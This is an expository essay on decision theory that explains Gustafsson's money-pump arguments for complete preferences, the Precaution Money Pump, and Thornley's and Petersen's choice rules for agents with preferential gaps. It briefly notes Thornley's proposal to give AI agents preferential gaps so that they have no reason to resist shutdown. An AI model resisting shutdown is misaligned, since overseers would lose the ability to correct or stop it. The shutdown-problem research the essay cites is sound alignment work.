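# Gustafsson's single-souring money pump and the case for complete preferences

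## Preferential gaps and the single-souring money pump

In decision theory, an agent has complete preferences when, for any two options, it either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one preferential gap, which is a pair of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Completeness is the first axiom of the standard theory of rational choice, but philosophers and economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether rationality requires it. Some arguments that it does describe a series of trades in which an agent with a gap can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The single-souring money pump is one such series, with only two trades. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses it as the first step in a longer argument that rational preferences have no gaps.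 The dispute also matters in practice, because Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proposes deliberately giving AI agents preferential gaps so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

### Preferences, prospects and money pumps

An agent ranks prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. For example, a fifty-fifty lottery between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea is a prospect. A cup of cocoa for certain is a sure prospect, because it has only one possible outcome.

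A preference relation records which prospects the agent regards as at least as preferred as which others. Gustafsson writes "X ≿ Y" for "X is at least as preferred as Y" and builds everything else from that one relation:

- X ≻ Y (the agent strictly prefers X): X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- X ∼ Y (the agent is indifferent): X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- X ∥ Y (the agent has a preferential gap): neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

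Completeness requires that, for any X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It allows strict preference in either direction and indifference, but not preferential gaps.

The axiom matters because of what economists and philosophers build on it. According to expected utility theory, there is a function u that gives every outcome o a number, such that X ≿ Y exactly when

Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in prospect X. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an agent that fits this formula cannot have a gap. In the other direction, Completeness and three further axioms together entail the formula, at least for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. One of the three is Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Gustafsson defends the axioms one at a time, and the arguments for the other three all assume Completeness. If Completeness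 falls, the rest of the project is in trouble too.

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to compare the options. A finite mind can therefore satisfy Completeness without already having an opinion about every pair of things, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers by following a procedure, without storing a table of all possible sums.

A money pump is easiest to see with preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson opens with a version of the earliest published example, from 1955. A professor holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B for the prestige, B to C for the same reason, and C to A because it pays a lot more. So the professor pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap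 C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

The same kind of argument can be made for other proposed requirements of rationality. It describes a possible situation in which an agent who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, will pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices lie ahead. It doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to meet such a dean, because the loss serves as evidence of a defect in the agent's preferences.

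### Telling a gap from indifference

One defence of Completeness doesn't rely on money pumps. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) records it as the claim that "people, in the end, make choices." Someone offered two things will take one of them. According to this defence, if they always take the same one, they prefer it, and if they waver, they must be indifferent. But wavering is equally consistent with a preferential gap. In 1954, Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from a gap. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage, Robert Aumann and others as having argued against treating completeness as a requirement of rationality.

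Indifference and preferential gaps differ in how the agent responds to small changes. Gustafsson calls a prospect a souring of X if it is just like X except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about, such as having one dollar less. A sweetening is the reverse. Every souring or sweetening turns indifference into a preference, but a preferential gap remains after at least some of them. Thornley illustrates indifference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If one loses a dollar, anybody would prefer the other. With a preferential gap, a person may have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at some pair of salaries, and still have none after one of the employers cuts its offer slightly.

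(Thornley uses the word "souring" more broadly, for anything the agent disprefers to X. The narrower sense, in which the soured prospect is the same thing made worse in one respect, is the one that matters for the money pump.)

Gustafsson partly stipulates this difference between gaps and indifference. If all the indifferences of an agent that fits expected utility theory were relabelled as gaps, and nothing else changed, the agent would be exactly as hard to exploit as before. A gap that behaved just like indifference would therefore make no practical difference. So Gustafsson counts an agent as indifferent between two options if any souring of either one would make it prefer the other, and uses "gap" only if some souring would still leave it without a preference.

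Such pairs seem fairly common. In Jean-Paul Sartre's well-known case, someone must choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, and it would be odd if a small extra inconvenience on one side settled the matter. Aumann gave another example in 1962. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The preference need not flip at an exact probability. There may be a range of probabilities over which the person has no preference either way, and small changes within that range don't create one.

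Philosophers discuss a parallel question about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes options such as studying law and studying philosophy as incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. Incomparability concerns how good the options are, while a preferential gap concerns an agent's attitudes, so either could occur without the other. The money pump works in much the same way for both, and some of the literature on it concerns value.

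### A gap in numbers

Another of Thornley's examples is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An owner might have no preference between them, and still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. The illustrative numbers that follow show that this attitude is coherent.

Suppose the owner values things in two ways, say for beauty and for sentiment, and cannot settle how to weigh one against the other. The egg scores 100 for beauty and 50 for sentiment, while the album scores 50 for beauty and 100 for sentiment. Each dollar counts for 1 on both scores. For the owner, X is at least as preferred as Y only if X scores at least as high as Y on both.

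Call the egg A, the egg minus one dollar A−, and the album B. Their scores are:

- A: (100, 50)
- A−: (99, 49)
- B: (50, 100)

A ranks above A− on both valuations, so the owner strictly prefers A. A− ranks above B on the first valuation and below it on the second, so there is a preferential gap between them. The same is true of A and B. In symbols, A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A.

The gap is wide but limited. The album is at least as good as the egg on both valuations only if the egg comes with a loss of at least $50, and the egg is at least as good on both only if it comes with a gain of at least $50.

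No single scale can reproduce this pattern. If "no preference" meant equal scores, then A and B would score the same, as would B and A−, so A and A− would too, although the owner prefers A. Averaging the two valuations gives 75 for both the egg and the album, but then losing one dollar would be enough to decide the choice, as it is when someone is indifferent. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes a line of work, going back to Truman Bewley and Teddy Seidenfeld among others, that uses several valuations at once. It replaces the single expected utility with a set of them and explains the gaps by disagreement within the set.

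### Two trades and a lost dollar

The owner starts with the egg. At node 1 (a node is a point where the agent has to choose), a dealer offers to trade the album for the egg. If the owner refuses, the dealing ends and the owner keeps the egg. If the owner accepts, the dealer offers at node 2 to return the egg in exchange for the album and one dollar. The owner can then refuse and keep the album, or accept and end up with the egg and one dollar less than at the start.

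| Choices | Final holding | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at node 1 | A (egg) | 100 | 50 |
| Accept at node 1, refuse at node 2 | B (album) | 50 | 100 |
| Accept at both nodes | A− (egg minus $1) | 99 | 49 |

Accepting at node 1 does not go against any preference between the items being traded, because the owner does not prefer the egg to the album. Accepting at node 2 does not either, because the owner does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. But an owner who accepts both times ends up with A−, even though they prefer A and could have had it by refusing at node 1.

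The first trade changes the two scores by −50 and +50, and the second changes them by +49 and −51. Each trade raises a different score, but together they lower both by one point. This loss depends on the preferential gap between egg and album remaining when the egg is soured by a dollar. An owner who used only the first valuation would refuse at node 1, and one who used only the second would refuse at node 2. An owner who averaged the two would be indifferent between egg and album and so might accept at node 1, but would refuse at node 2, where the album scores 75 and the soured egg 74.

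### Foresight, and pumps that force

A money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent can see the whole decision tree in advance, so the owner must know about both offers from the beginning. If the second offer comes as a surprise, the owner may regret having swapped the egg at all, but that regret reflects a lack of information, and losing money to somebody who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality.

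An agent that can see the whole decision tree can avoid many simple money pumps by planning ahead. It usually does this by backward induction, predicting what it would choose at the last node, using that prediction to choose at the node before, and so on back to the start. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson applies this method to a version of the professor's predicament in which only the last trade costs anything. The professor is offered a swap of A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, where A− is the full professorship minus a payment small enough that the professor still prefers it to B. At the last node the professor would take A−. Swapping C for B at the second node would therefore lead to A−, and the professor would rather keep C. So the professor accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

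Rearranging the offers brings the loss back. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for the payment first. The professor can take A− or decline, then take B or decline, and finally take C or keep A. At the last node the professor would take C, preferring it to A. The choice at the second node is therefore between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first choice is then between A− and B, so the professor takes A−, paying for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson calls a pump like this forcing, because a strict preference settles every choice and rationality therefore requires the agent to go along with its own loss at every node.

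The single-souring pump is non-forcing, meaning that no step in it looks irrational but at least one step is not required. Backward induction can't determine what the owner will do at node 2, where they might pick either the album or the soured egg, so they have no firm prediction to reason from at node 1. If the owner tossed a fair coin at each node, the chance of losing the dollar would be one in four.

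The scheme is a poor one for the dealer because the owner can stop after the first trade. The owner then keeps the album, and nothing has gone wrong for them, while the dealer has swapped an album for an egg and may not have wanted to. The owner's preferences permit the loss but don't require it. A defender of gaps can therefore accept everything in the decision tree and still add a rule against ending up with something worse than an option one has already turned down.

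### Where the case comes from, and what Gustafsson does with it

Gustafsson credits the tree to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who set out a version of it in 1997 with hot drinks. Someone about to drink a cup of hot tea swaps it for a coffee that is incomparable with it in taste, then swaps the coffee for a slightly cooler cup of tea. Chang used the example against the view that a choice between incomparable things can be justified even though no comparison supports it. Chang argued that anyone who holds this view must explain how practical reason stops a person from trading step by step down to something worse.

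Martin Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, turned the case into an explicit argument about objects that are "on a par", a relation Chang had proposed as a fourth possibility beside better, worse and equally good. The central premise is that value guides choice. It is not permitted to choose the less valuable of two objects, but it is permitted to choose either if they are equally valuable or on a par. If so, both trades are permitted, and somebody who makes only permitted choices can be a victim of the pump.

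Gustafsson objects that this assumes a myopic agent, one that assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. The objection seems right, because Peterson's premise covers a straight choice between the egg and the album, which an owner who knows the whole tree does not face at node 1. Accepting at node 1 leads to a further choice, where the owner might pick a worse version of what they already hold. Moving to node 2 can therefore be a mistake even if it would be fine to take the album when nothing else is on offer.

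Gustafsson himself reaches this verdict. Going on to node 2 can lead to something worse than the egg and cannot lead to anything the owner prefers to it, so a rational owner who foresees this keeps the egg, and the pump fails. Gustafsson instead bases the case for Completeness on a longer tree, the Precaution Money Pump, which exploits agents who are cautious in this way.

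## Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences are complete

The Precaution Money Pump works only against a cautious owner, so Gustafsson first has to show that rationality requires caution. Before setting up the trades, he derives a principle called Minimal Unidimensional Precaution from several weaker assumptions.

### Why rationality would require caution

Suppose an agent prefers X to X−, a souring of X, but does not prefer Y to X−. The agent can take X now or move on to a choice between X− and Y. According to Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, an agent who knows all this should take X. In the example, X is the egg, X− is the egg minus a dollar and Y is the album, so by this principle the owner should keep the egg.

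The derivation starts from the Principle of Unexploitability, which every money-pump argument assumes. According to this principle, it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free by walking away from all the offers. Gustafsson also needs a wider version, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, according to which it is irrational in any two-step choice of this shape to turn down X and then take X−, whether or not the agent would have kept X by walking away. An owner who swaps the egg for the album and then pays a dollar to swap back has therefore acted irrationally. Gustafsson must still determine which of the two trades was the mistake.

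According to the Principle of Rational Decomposition, at least one of these choices must have been irrational. The principle holds that if an agent's sequence of choices is irrational but its preferences and degrees of belief are not, then some choice in the sequence is irrational. This is because agents can only choose at particular moments, so a rule that prohibited the sequence but none of the choices in it would never keep the agent from completing it.

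Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. Someone is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping A for B makes sense on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− makes sense on the second. But A is better than A− on both rankings, so making both trades is a mistake on either. Each choice then looks acceptable although the sequence isn't. Gustafsson replies that this again assumes a myopic agent. Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent wrongly expects to keep B. Gustafsson answers that a fault in the sequence alone would still give the agent nothing to act on. You might respond that the fault would count against the trade that completes the sequence, but then that trade is irrational, so Rational Decomposition is still true and you have rejected the next premise instead.

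That premise is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of the options at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Once the owner holds the album, the original egg is out of reach. The remaining options are the album and the soured egg, and the owner prefers neither to the other, so taking the soured egg isn't irrational. The mistake must have been the swap at node 1. Regret also suggests this, because an owner who ends up with the soured egg has reason to regret giving up the original egg, but not the album, which they did not prefer to the soured egg.

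So far, this shows only that the swap is irrational if the owner goes on to buy back the egg. Someone who swaps and then keeps the album might have done nothing wrong. Gustafsson used to hold this view but now rejects it because it violates the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. Under that principle, whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent predicts about later choices, but not on what those choices turn out to be. The swap is therefore irrational whatever the owner does next, and the same reasoning applies to every choice with this structure.

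This is hard to accept when the owner is certain of keeping the album. Imagine an owner who always chooses the album when they have no preference between it and the alternative. They swap the egg for the album, refuse to swap back, as they knew they would, and lose nothing, so they seem to have no need for caution. Gustafsson points out that the derivation holds whatever the owner expects. If this owner had bought back the egg, the sequence would have been irrational and the mistake would have been the swap. They would have made that swap with the same beliefs. According to Gustafsson, the swap seems harmless because we are inclined to think it would be irrational for such an owner to break their rule at node 2. But that thought contradicts Decision-Tree Separability. If the thought is correct, the derivation fails, because the mistake could be at node 2 instead.

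Gustafsson also offers a more general rule, with an argument that is slightly less conclusive. A rationally allowed outcome of an option is one that the agent can reach by choosing the option and then making no irrational choices. According to precautionary backward induction, it is irrational to choose X over Y if two conditions hold:

- some rationally allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some rationally allowed outcome of Y;
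- no rationally allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than any rationally allowed outcome of X.

Under either principle, the owner keeps the egg in the single-souring pump, because moving on has a possible downside and no upside.

Neither one helps in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where both options at the first node lead to a second choice, and at either second choice the owner might pay for something they could have had for free. But this pump isn't a plausible exploitation scheme, because the dealer might end up merely trading the album for the egg.

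### Four offers and a dollar paid at the start

In the Precaution Money Pump, the owner starts with the egg and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping if the owner accepts one. An owner who refuses all four keeps the egg and pays nothing. The scores are for beauty and sentiment, as before.

| Node | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−: egg minus $1 (99, 49) | Go to node 2 |
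| 2 | A−−: egg minus $2 (98, 48) | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | B: album (50, 100) | Go to node 4 |
| 4 | B−: album minus $1 (49, 99) | A: egg (100, 50) |

The owner knows the whole tree and works backwards from the end.

At node 4, the owner chooses between the egg and the album minus a dollar. The egg scores higher for beauty and the album higher for sentiment, so the owner has no preference and might choose either.

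At node 3, the owner can take the album or move on to node 4. Moving on might lead to the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album on both valuations. It might also lead to the egg, which the owner does not prefer to the album, or even to the album minus a dollar. Precaution therefore requires taking the album.

Since the owner would take the album at node 3, the choice at node 2 is effectively between the egg minus two dollars and the album. Their scores are (98, 48) and (50, 100), so there is another gap, and the owner might choose either.

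At node 1, the owner can take the egg minus one dollar. Refusing might lead to the egg minus two dollars, which is worse, or to the album, which the owner does not prefer to the egg minus one dollar. Precaution requires the owner to accept, so they pay a dollar for an egg they already had.

The owner can see that refusing every offer would leave them with the egg for free. They don't follow that plan because they predict that they would abandon it at node 3, where a cautious owner would not regard refusing as rational and so takes the album. In the single-souring pump, by contrast, the unsoured egg is on offer at the first node, and a cautious owner chooses it there.

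The loss depends on the gaps in the owner's preferences. An owner who cared only about beauty would refuse all four offers and keep the egg, and one who cared only about sentiment would refuse the first two and take the album, so neither would pay anything. An owner who averaged the two scores would also pay nothing. She would choose the egg over the soured album at node 4 and be indifferent between the album and the egg at node 3, so she would refuse both versions of the soured egg.

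Unlike the single-souring pump, this one is forcing, because the owner makes only one choice and rationality requires it. The loss can also be large if small differences in money never settle the comparison. Gustafsson describes a ruinous version in which the agent first decides whether to pay the dealer a large sum to go away. If the agent refuses, they face a long series of Precaution Money Pumps with gradually smaller payments.

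### Reasoning about nodes that a rational agent never reaches

Backward induction has a well-known difficulty. To decide what to do at node 1, the owner predicts how they would choose at nodes 3 and 4. But they may have to choose irrationally to reach those nodes, and it isn't obvious that someone who has just been irrational should still trust themselves to be rational later.

Gustafsson avoids this with the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. The proof then rules out later nodes in three steps.

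1. Suppose the owner could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. They would still be rational at node 4, where they might choose either option, so refusing the album at node 3 would be irrational. But they have to refuse it to reach node 4, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose they could reach nodes 2 and 3 in this way. Given step 1, refusing the album at node 3 must be irrational, so they would take it. At node 2 they might then choose either the egg minus two dollars or the album. That makes it irrational to refuse the offer at node 1, which they have to do to reach node 2. This is another contradiction.
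3. Suppose they could reach just node 2 in this way. Given step 2, refusing the offer at node 2 must be irrational, so they would take the egg minus two dollars. The choice at node 1 is then between losing one dollar and losing two, and it is irrational to refuse the smaller loss. So they can't reach node 2 rationally either.

The only rational choice at node 1 is therefore to pay the dollar. The proof still uses precaution in steps 1 and 2, but it never relies on predicting how someone would behave after making a mistake.

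### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions:

- Backward induction, at nodes the agent can reach without irrational choices.
- The Principle of Unexploitability.
- The Irrationality of Single Sourings.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition.
- Decision-Tree Separability.
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.
- Weak Insensitivity to Souring: if there is a gap between two options, it survives some souring of at least one of them.
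- Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity: if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
- The possibility of the Precaution Money Pump: an agent could face this series of offers.
- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation.

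Weak Insensitivity to Souring is the stipulation that distinguishes gaps from indifference. The Irrationality of Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence are used only to derive Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, so anyone who finds that principle plausible in its own right can do without them. The argument depends most on Decision-Tree Separability, and in an online discussion Gustafsson describes the argument as having two parts, the money pump and a separate defence of separability.

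The Irrationality of Single Sourings also covers cases that the Principle of Unexploitability does not. An owner who refuses the album at node 3 and then takes the album minus a dollar at node 4 has chosen badly, but they haven't paid for something they started with, because they started with the egg. An aversion to exploitation is therefore not enough to make the owner cautious at node 3. The argument needs the further claim that it is irrational to turn down an option and then take a worse version of it, even when the agent could not have kept that option just by walking away. That claim seems plausible, but someone could accept the Principle of Unexploitability without accepting it.

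### Do gaps tolerate souring on both sides?

The single-souring pump makes only the egg worse. The Precaution Money Pump also makes the album worse, and that step uses Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity.

Suppose the gap were one-sided, so that the owner had no preference between the album and a slightly worse egg, but would prefer the egg if the album were soured at all. At node 4 they would choose the egg over the soured album. Moving on from node 3 would then lead to the egg, so the owner might either move on or take the album. Refusing at node 1 would therefore lead to the egg or the album, both for free, so the owner would have no reason to pay and the pump would fail.

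Gustafsson defends symmetry by describing a gap as a kind of perplexity about how two things compare. If the perplexity persists when one item gets slightly worse, it should also persist when the other does instead. The model with two valuations supports this. For there to be a gap, the egg must score higher on one valuation and the album on the other. Each leads by some margin, so either can get slightly worse without losing its lead. The same is true for any finite number of valuations, provided that the agent prefers X to Y only when they all agree and that sourings can be arbitrarily small. A defender of gaps who thinks of them this way can't easily reject symmetry.

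A more unusual objection starts from the possibility that you can't compare existing with never having existed. Your existence could easily be a little worse, but it is hard to see how never having existed could be soured, since you would have no money to lose and no headaches to suffer. This gap would therefore tolerate souring only on the side of existence.

Gustafsson replies by restricting both expected utility theory and the symmetry principle to prospects whose outcomes could occur in some decision problem that you might face. You will never have to choose whether to have existed, so the argument no longer shows that you must rank that pair, but that matters little in a theory of choice. The argument still covers the cases that people find difficult, such as careers, drinks and wedding albums, since all of these can come with a small fee.

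### From one possible case to a general requirement

The four offers show at most that an owner with gaps gets into trouble in one peculiar situation. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability extends this conclusion to all situations. Gustafsson's idea is that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether you are rational should not depend on the situation you happen to be in. An owner who never meets the dealer has the same preferences as one who does, so if the preferences are defective in one case, they are defective in both.

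The principle applies only when the loss is forced. An owner in the single-souring pump can avoid the loss by keeping the egg, so that pump doesn't trigger the principle. The longer tree does trigger it, provided that rationality requires precaution.

We can test the principle by checking whether it also implies that clearly acceptable preferences are irrational. Suppose a dealer offers you an infinite series of trades, each of which gives you more money. You can stop after any trade and keep what you have gained, but if you accept them all, you must return everything and pay an extra sum. Each trade looks like an improvement. If rationality required you to accept every one, preferring more money to less would force you into a loss, and the principle would imply that this preference is irrational.

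Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require you to accept every trade. If it did, you would foresee that accepting the first trade would end in a loss, and you would refuse it. But wherever you stop, you could have made more money by stopping later, so the principle is defensible only if passing up a gain isn't irrational in itself. That is why Gustafsson treats paying for what you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat merely doing less well than you could have as one.

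A defender of gaps could still reject the principle and say that the owner is rational but unlucky to have met this dealer. But the argument against the professor's circular preferences uses the same principle, so anyone who rejects it can no longer use a money pump to show that circular preferences are irrational in general.

We also can't infer from the principle how actual agents will behave. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. A merely possible series of offers can support the claim about rationality. To predict how artificial agents will behave, we would also have to consider which offers they are likely to receive and whether they would choose as Gustafsson's principles require.

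### Why the other axioms need this one

The argument for Completeness does not use any of the other axioms of expected utility theory. The arguments for the other three axioms use Completeness to rule out violations to which the relevant money pump does not apply.

Transitivity is the simplest example. Suppose that A ≿ B and B ≿ C, but not A ≿ C. If preferences are complete, the agent must prefer C to A, which the dealer can exploit. If gaps are allowed, the agent may have no preference between C and A. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays at the start because they predict that they would trade A for C at the last node. With a gap between A and C, they might refuse that trade, so the prediction fails.

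Under the third axiom, Independence, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery between A and C to one between B and C with the same probabilities, as long as A and B each have some chance of coming up. An agent with gaps in its preferences might prefer A to B but have no preference between the two lotteries. Gustafsson's money pump for Independence works only against an agent who prefers the lottery with B, so Gustafsson relies on Completeness to rule out this case.

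Continuity, the last axiom, requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Here too, Completeness excludes agents who violate the axiom by having a gap between B and one of the lotteries. The argument for Continuity also uses Transitivity and Independence, so it depends on Completeness indirectly.

Without Completeness, Gustafsson can still argue that a chain of options, each at least as preferred as the next, should never end in one that the agent strictly prefers to the first. There is also a money pump for a weaker form of Independence, on which an agent who prefers A to B should not prefer a lottery with B to an otherwise identical lottery with A. But these principles are too weak to yield expected utility theory.

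Someone with incomplete preferences can still be orderly in other ways. The owner of the egg, for example, satisfies Transitivity, because if X scores at least as high as Y on both valuations, and Y at least as high as Z, then X scores at least as high as Z on both. But without Completeness, Gustafsson would lose the means of showing that rationality requires such order.

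## Choice rules that keep the gaps and avoid the loss

Gustafsson's cautious owner pays a dollar because, if they reached node 4, they might take the album minus a dollar after turning down the album itself. A rule against making that choice would remove this reason to pay. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed such a rule, and both rules use the agent's earlier choices to settle cases that its preferences leave open.

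### Thornley's policy

In 2023, Thornley proposed a policy: never choose anything you strictly disprefer to an option you have already turned down. In the single-souring pump, an owner who swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. They prefer the egg to the soured egg, so under the policy they keep the album and lose nothing. An owner who keeps the egg at node 1 also loses nothing, and both owners still have a gap between the album and the soured egg.

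Thornley argues that the policy never makes agents choose against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know all the offers in advance, and they use backward induction. Such choices would make the policy less attractive. In the simplest tree, the agent can take X at node 1 or move on to a choice between Y and Z.

1. The agent moves on only if it doesn't prefer X to both Y and Z. Otherwise backward induction would have led it to take X.
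2. Suppose the policy then makes the agent choose against a preference. It must prohibit one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leave only Z, even though the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Z as well. It therefore prefers X to both, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley adds that the proof is easy to extend to larger trees.

This policy relies on the owner foreseeing later choices. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, and the dealer then unexpectedly makes them either pay $60 to keep the album or pay $1 to get the egg back. The album minus $60 scores (−10, 40) and the egg minus $1 scores (99, 49). The original egg, at (100, 50), beats both, so the policy prohibits both options. An owner who had known about this choice would have kept the egg.

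### Why the owner has to compare whole plans

In the Precaution Money Pump, Thornley's policy changes what the owner expects to do at the later nodes. At node 4 they have turned down the album, so they can't take the soured album and must take the egg. So at node 3 they are choosing between the album and the egg, and might pick either. At node 2 they have turned down the egg minus one dollar, so they can't take the egg minus two. Under the policy, then, refusing the first offer leads to either the egg or the album for free.

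Under the policy, the owner no longer has to pay, but they still can. The policy doesn't apply to the first offer, because at node 1 they haven't turned anything down yet. If they expect to pick the album at node 3, they are effectively comparing the album with the egg minus a dollar, and they have no preference between those. They might take the egg minus a dollar, although refusing all four offers would have left them with the egg.

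Thornley describes the policy as making an agent immune to every possible money pump for Completeness. On a literal reading that is slightly too strong. The policy turns a forced loss into a possible one, and the owner needs something else to rule it out. Comparing whole plans is enough:

| Plan | Final holding | Scores | Worse than another plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at node 1 | Egg minus $1 | (99, 49) | Yes, refusing everything |
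| Accept at node 2 | Egg minus $2 | (98, 48) | Yes, refusing everything |
| Accept at node 3 | Album | (50, 100) | No |
| Accept at node 4 | Album minus $1 | (49, 99) | Yes, accepting at node 3 |
| Refuse everything | Egg | (100, 50) | No |

An owner who rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan will refuse the first two offers. Thornley's policy then prevents them from ending up with the soured album.

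If taking the soured album at node 4 were irrational, Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction would also imply that the owner shouldn't pay. Refusing the first offer would then lead either to the egg, which is better than the egg minus a dollar, or to the album, which isn't worse. But if Thornley's policy is just a habit, the soured album is still a rationally allowed outcome, and Gustafsson's argument still works.

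### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment published online in 2023, Petersen builds the comparison of plans into the choice rule. Petersen's agents don't need transitive preferences, only ones that meet Suzumura consistency, a condition introduced by the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Under this condition, if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. This rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference. The condition holds exactly when someone could fill in all the agent's gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking.

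In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, and proposes a choice rule called Strong Maximality. Under this rule, you first eliminate every option to which you prefer some other option. You then eliminate any option that you regard as exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeat this step until you can eliminate no more.

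For example, suppose you prefer cocoa to coffee, are indifferent between coffee and tea, and have no preference between cocoa and tea. The usual rule, Maximality, allows any option unless you prefer another to it, so you could choose cocoa or tea. Strong Maximality also rules out tea, because tea is no better than the coffee you have rejected. The two rules agree when preferences are transitive, as the egg owner's are. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent.

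Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is acceptable at a node if:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available there; and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy earlier on.

At node 2 of the single-souring pump, keeping the album and buying back the egg both pass the first test. At node 1, the plan of ending up with the album was acceptable, but the plan of ending up with the soured egg was not, because keeping the egg was better. The owner therefore keeps the album. Petersen also summarises the second condition as avoiding plans that another such plan "previously strictly dominated". That summary is misleading here, because the album never dominated the soured egg; the original egg did, but it is no longer available at node 2. The condition depends on whether each plan was acceptable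 when the original egg was still available.

In the Precaution Money Pump, DSM excludes both versions of the soured egg from the beginning. If the owner reaches node 4, DSM also excludes the soured album, which was worse than the album at node 3. The owner can still end up with either the egg or the album.

The condition about the past only breaks ties between plans that are acceptable now, so an agent following DSM never has to choose against a current preference. DSM also handles the surprise demand for $60 better. The owner prefers the egg minus $1 to the album minus $60, so they choose the egg minus $1, even though they wish they had kept the original egg.

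### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if there is no possibility that it will accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The single-souring pump threatens only opportunism, which is the stronger property.

Even a myopic agent is unexploitable if it is Suzumura consistent, follows Strong Maximality and faces no uncertainty. This is compatible with Gustafsson's argument because he and Petersen mean different things by a forced loss. For Petersen, a pump is non-forcing whenever it passes through a node where more than one option is acceptable. In the Precaution Money Pump, Gustafsson's owner takes the album at node 3 because of a principle of caution, not because they strictly prefer it to what might follow.

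Opportunism takes planning, and decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan. Petersen considers three approaches:

- **Naive choice.** The agent picks a plan it likes from all those available and starts on it, without asking whether it will later change course. It does the same again at each node.
- **Sophisticated choice.** The agent uses backward induction, and so chooses only plans that it expects to carry out.
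- **Resolute choice.** The agent picks a plan at the beginning and carries it out, even if it comes to prefer something else along the way.

Naive choice alone is risky. Gustafsson shows that a naive professor with circular preferences can set out to get the associate professorship and then, once there, pay to trade it for the original contract. By then, keeping that contract for free is no longer an available plan, so the professor doesn't compare paying with it. A naive owner of the egg could make the same mistake at node 2. DSM prevents this because it makes the choice depend on how the plans compared earlier.

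Petersen proves that, under certainty, a naive agent following DSM can reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others. The set of acceptable outcomes therefore neither shrinks nor grows over time.

With uncertainty, the decision tree also has nodes where chance determines what happens next. A plan then has to specify what to do after each outcome, and the agent prefers one plan to another only if all of its valuations agree. The same consistency holds for naive agents if their preferences are stable and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The second condition fails in problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it expects the agent to do later.

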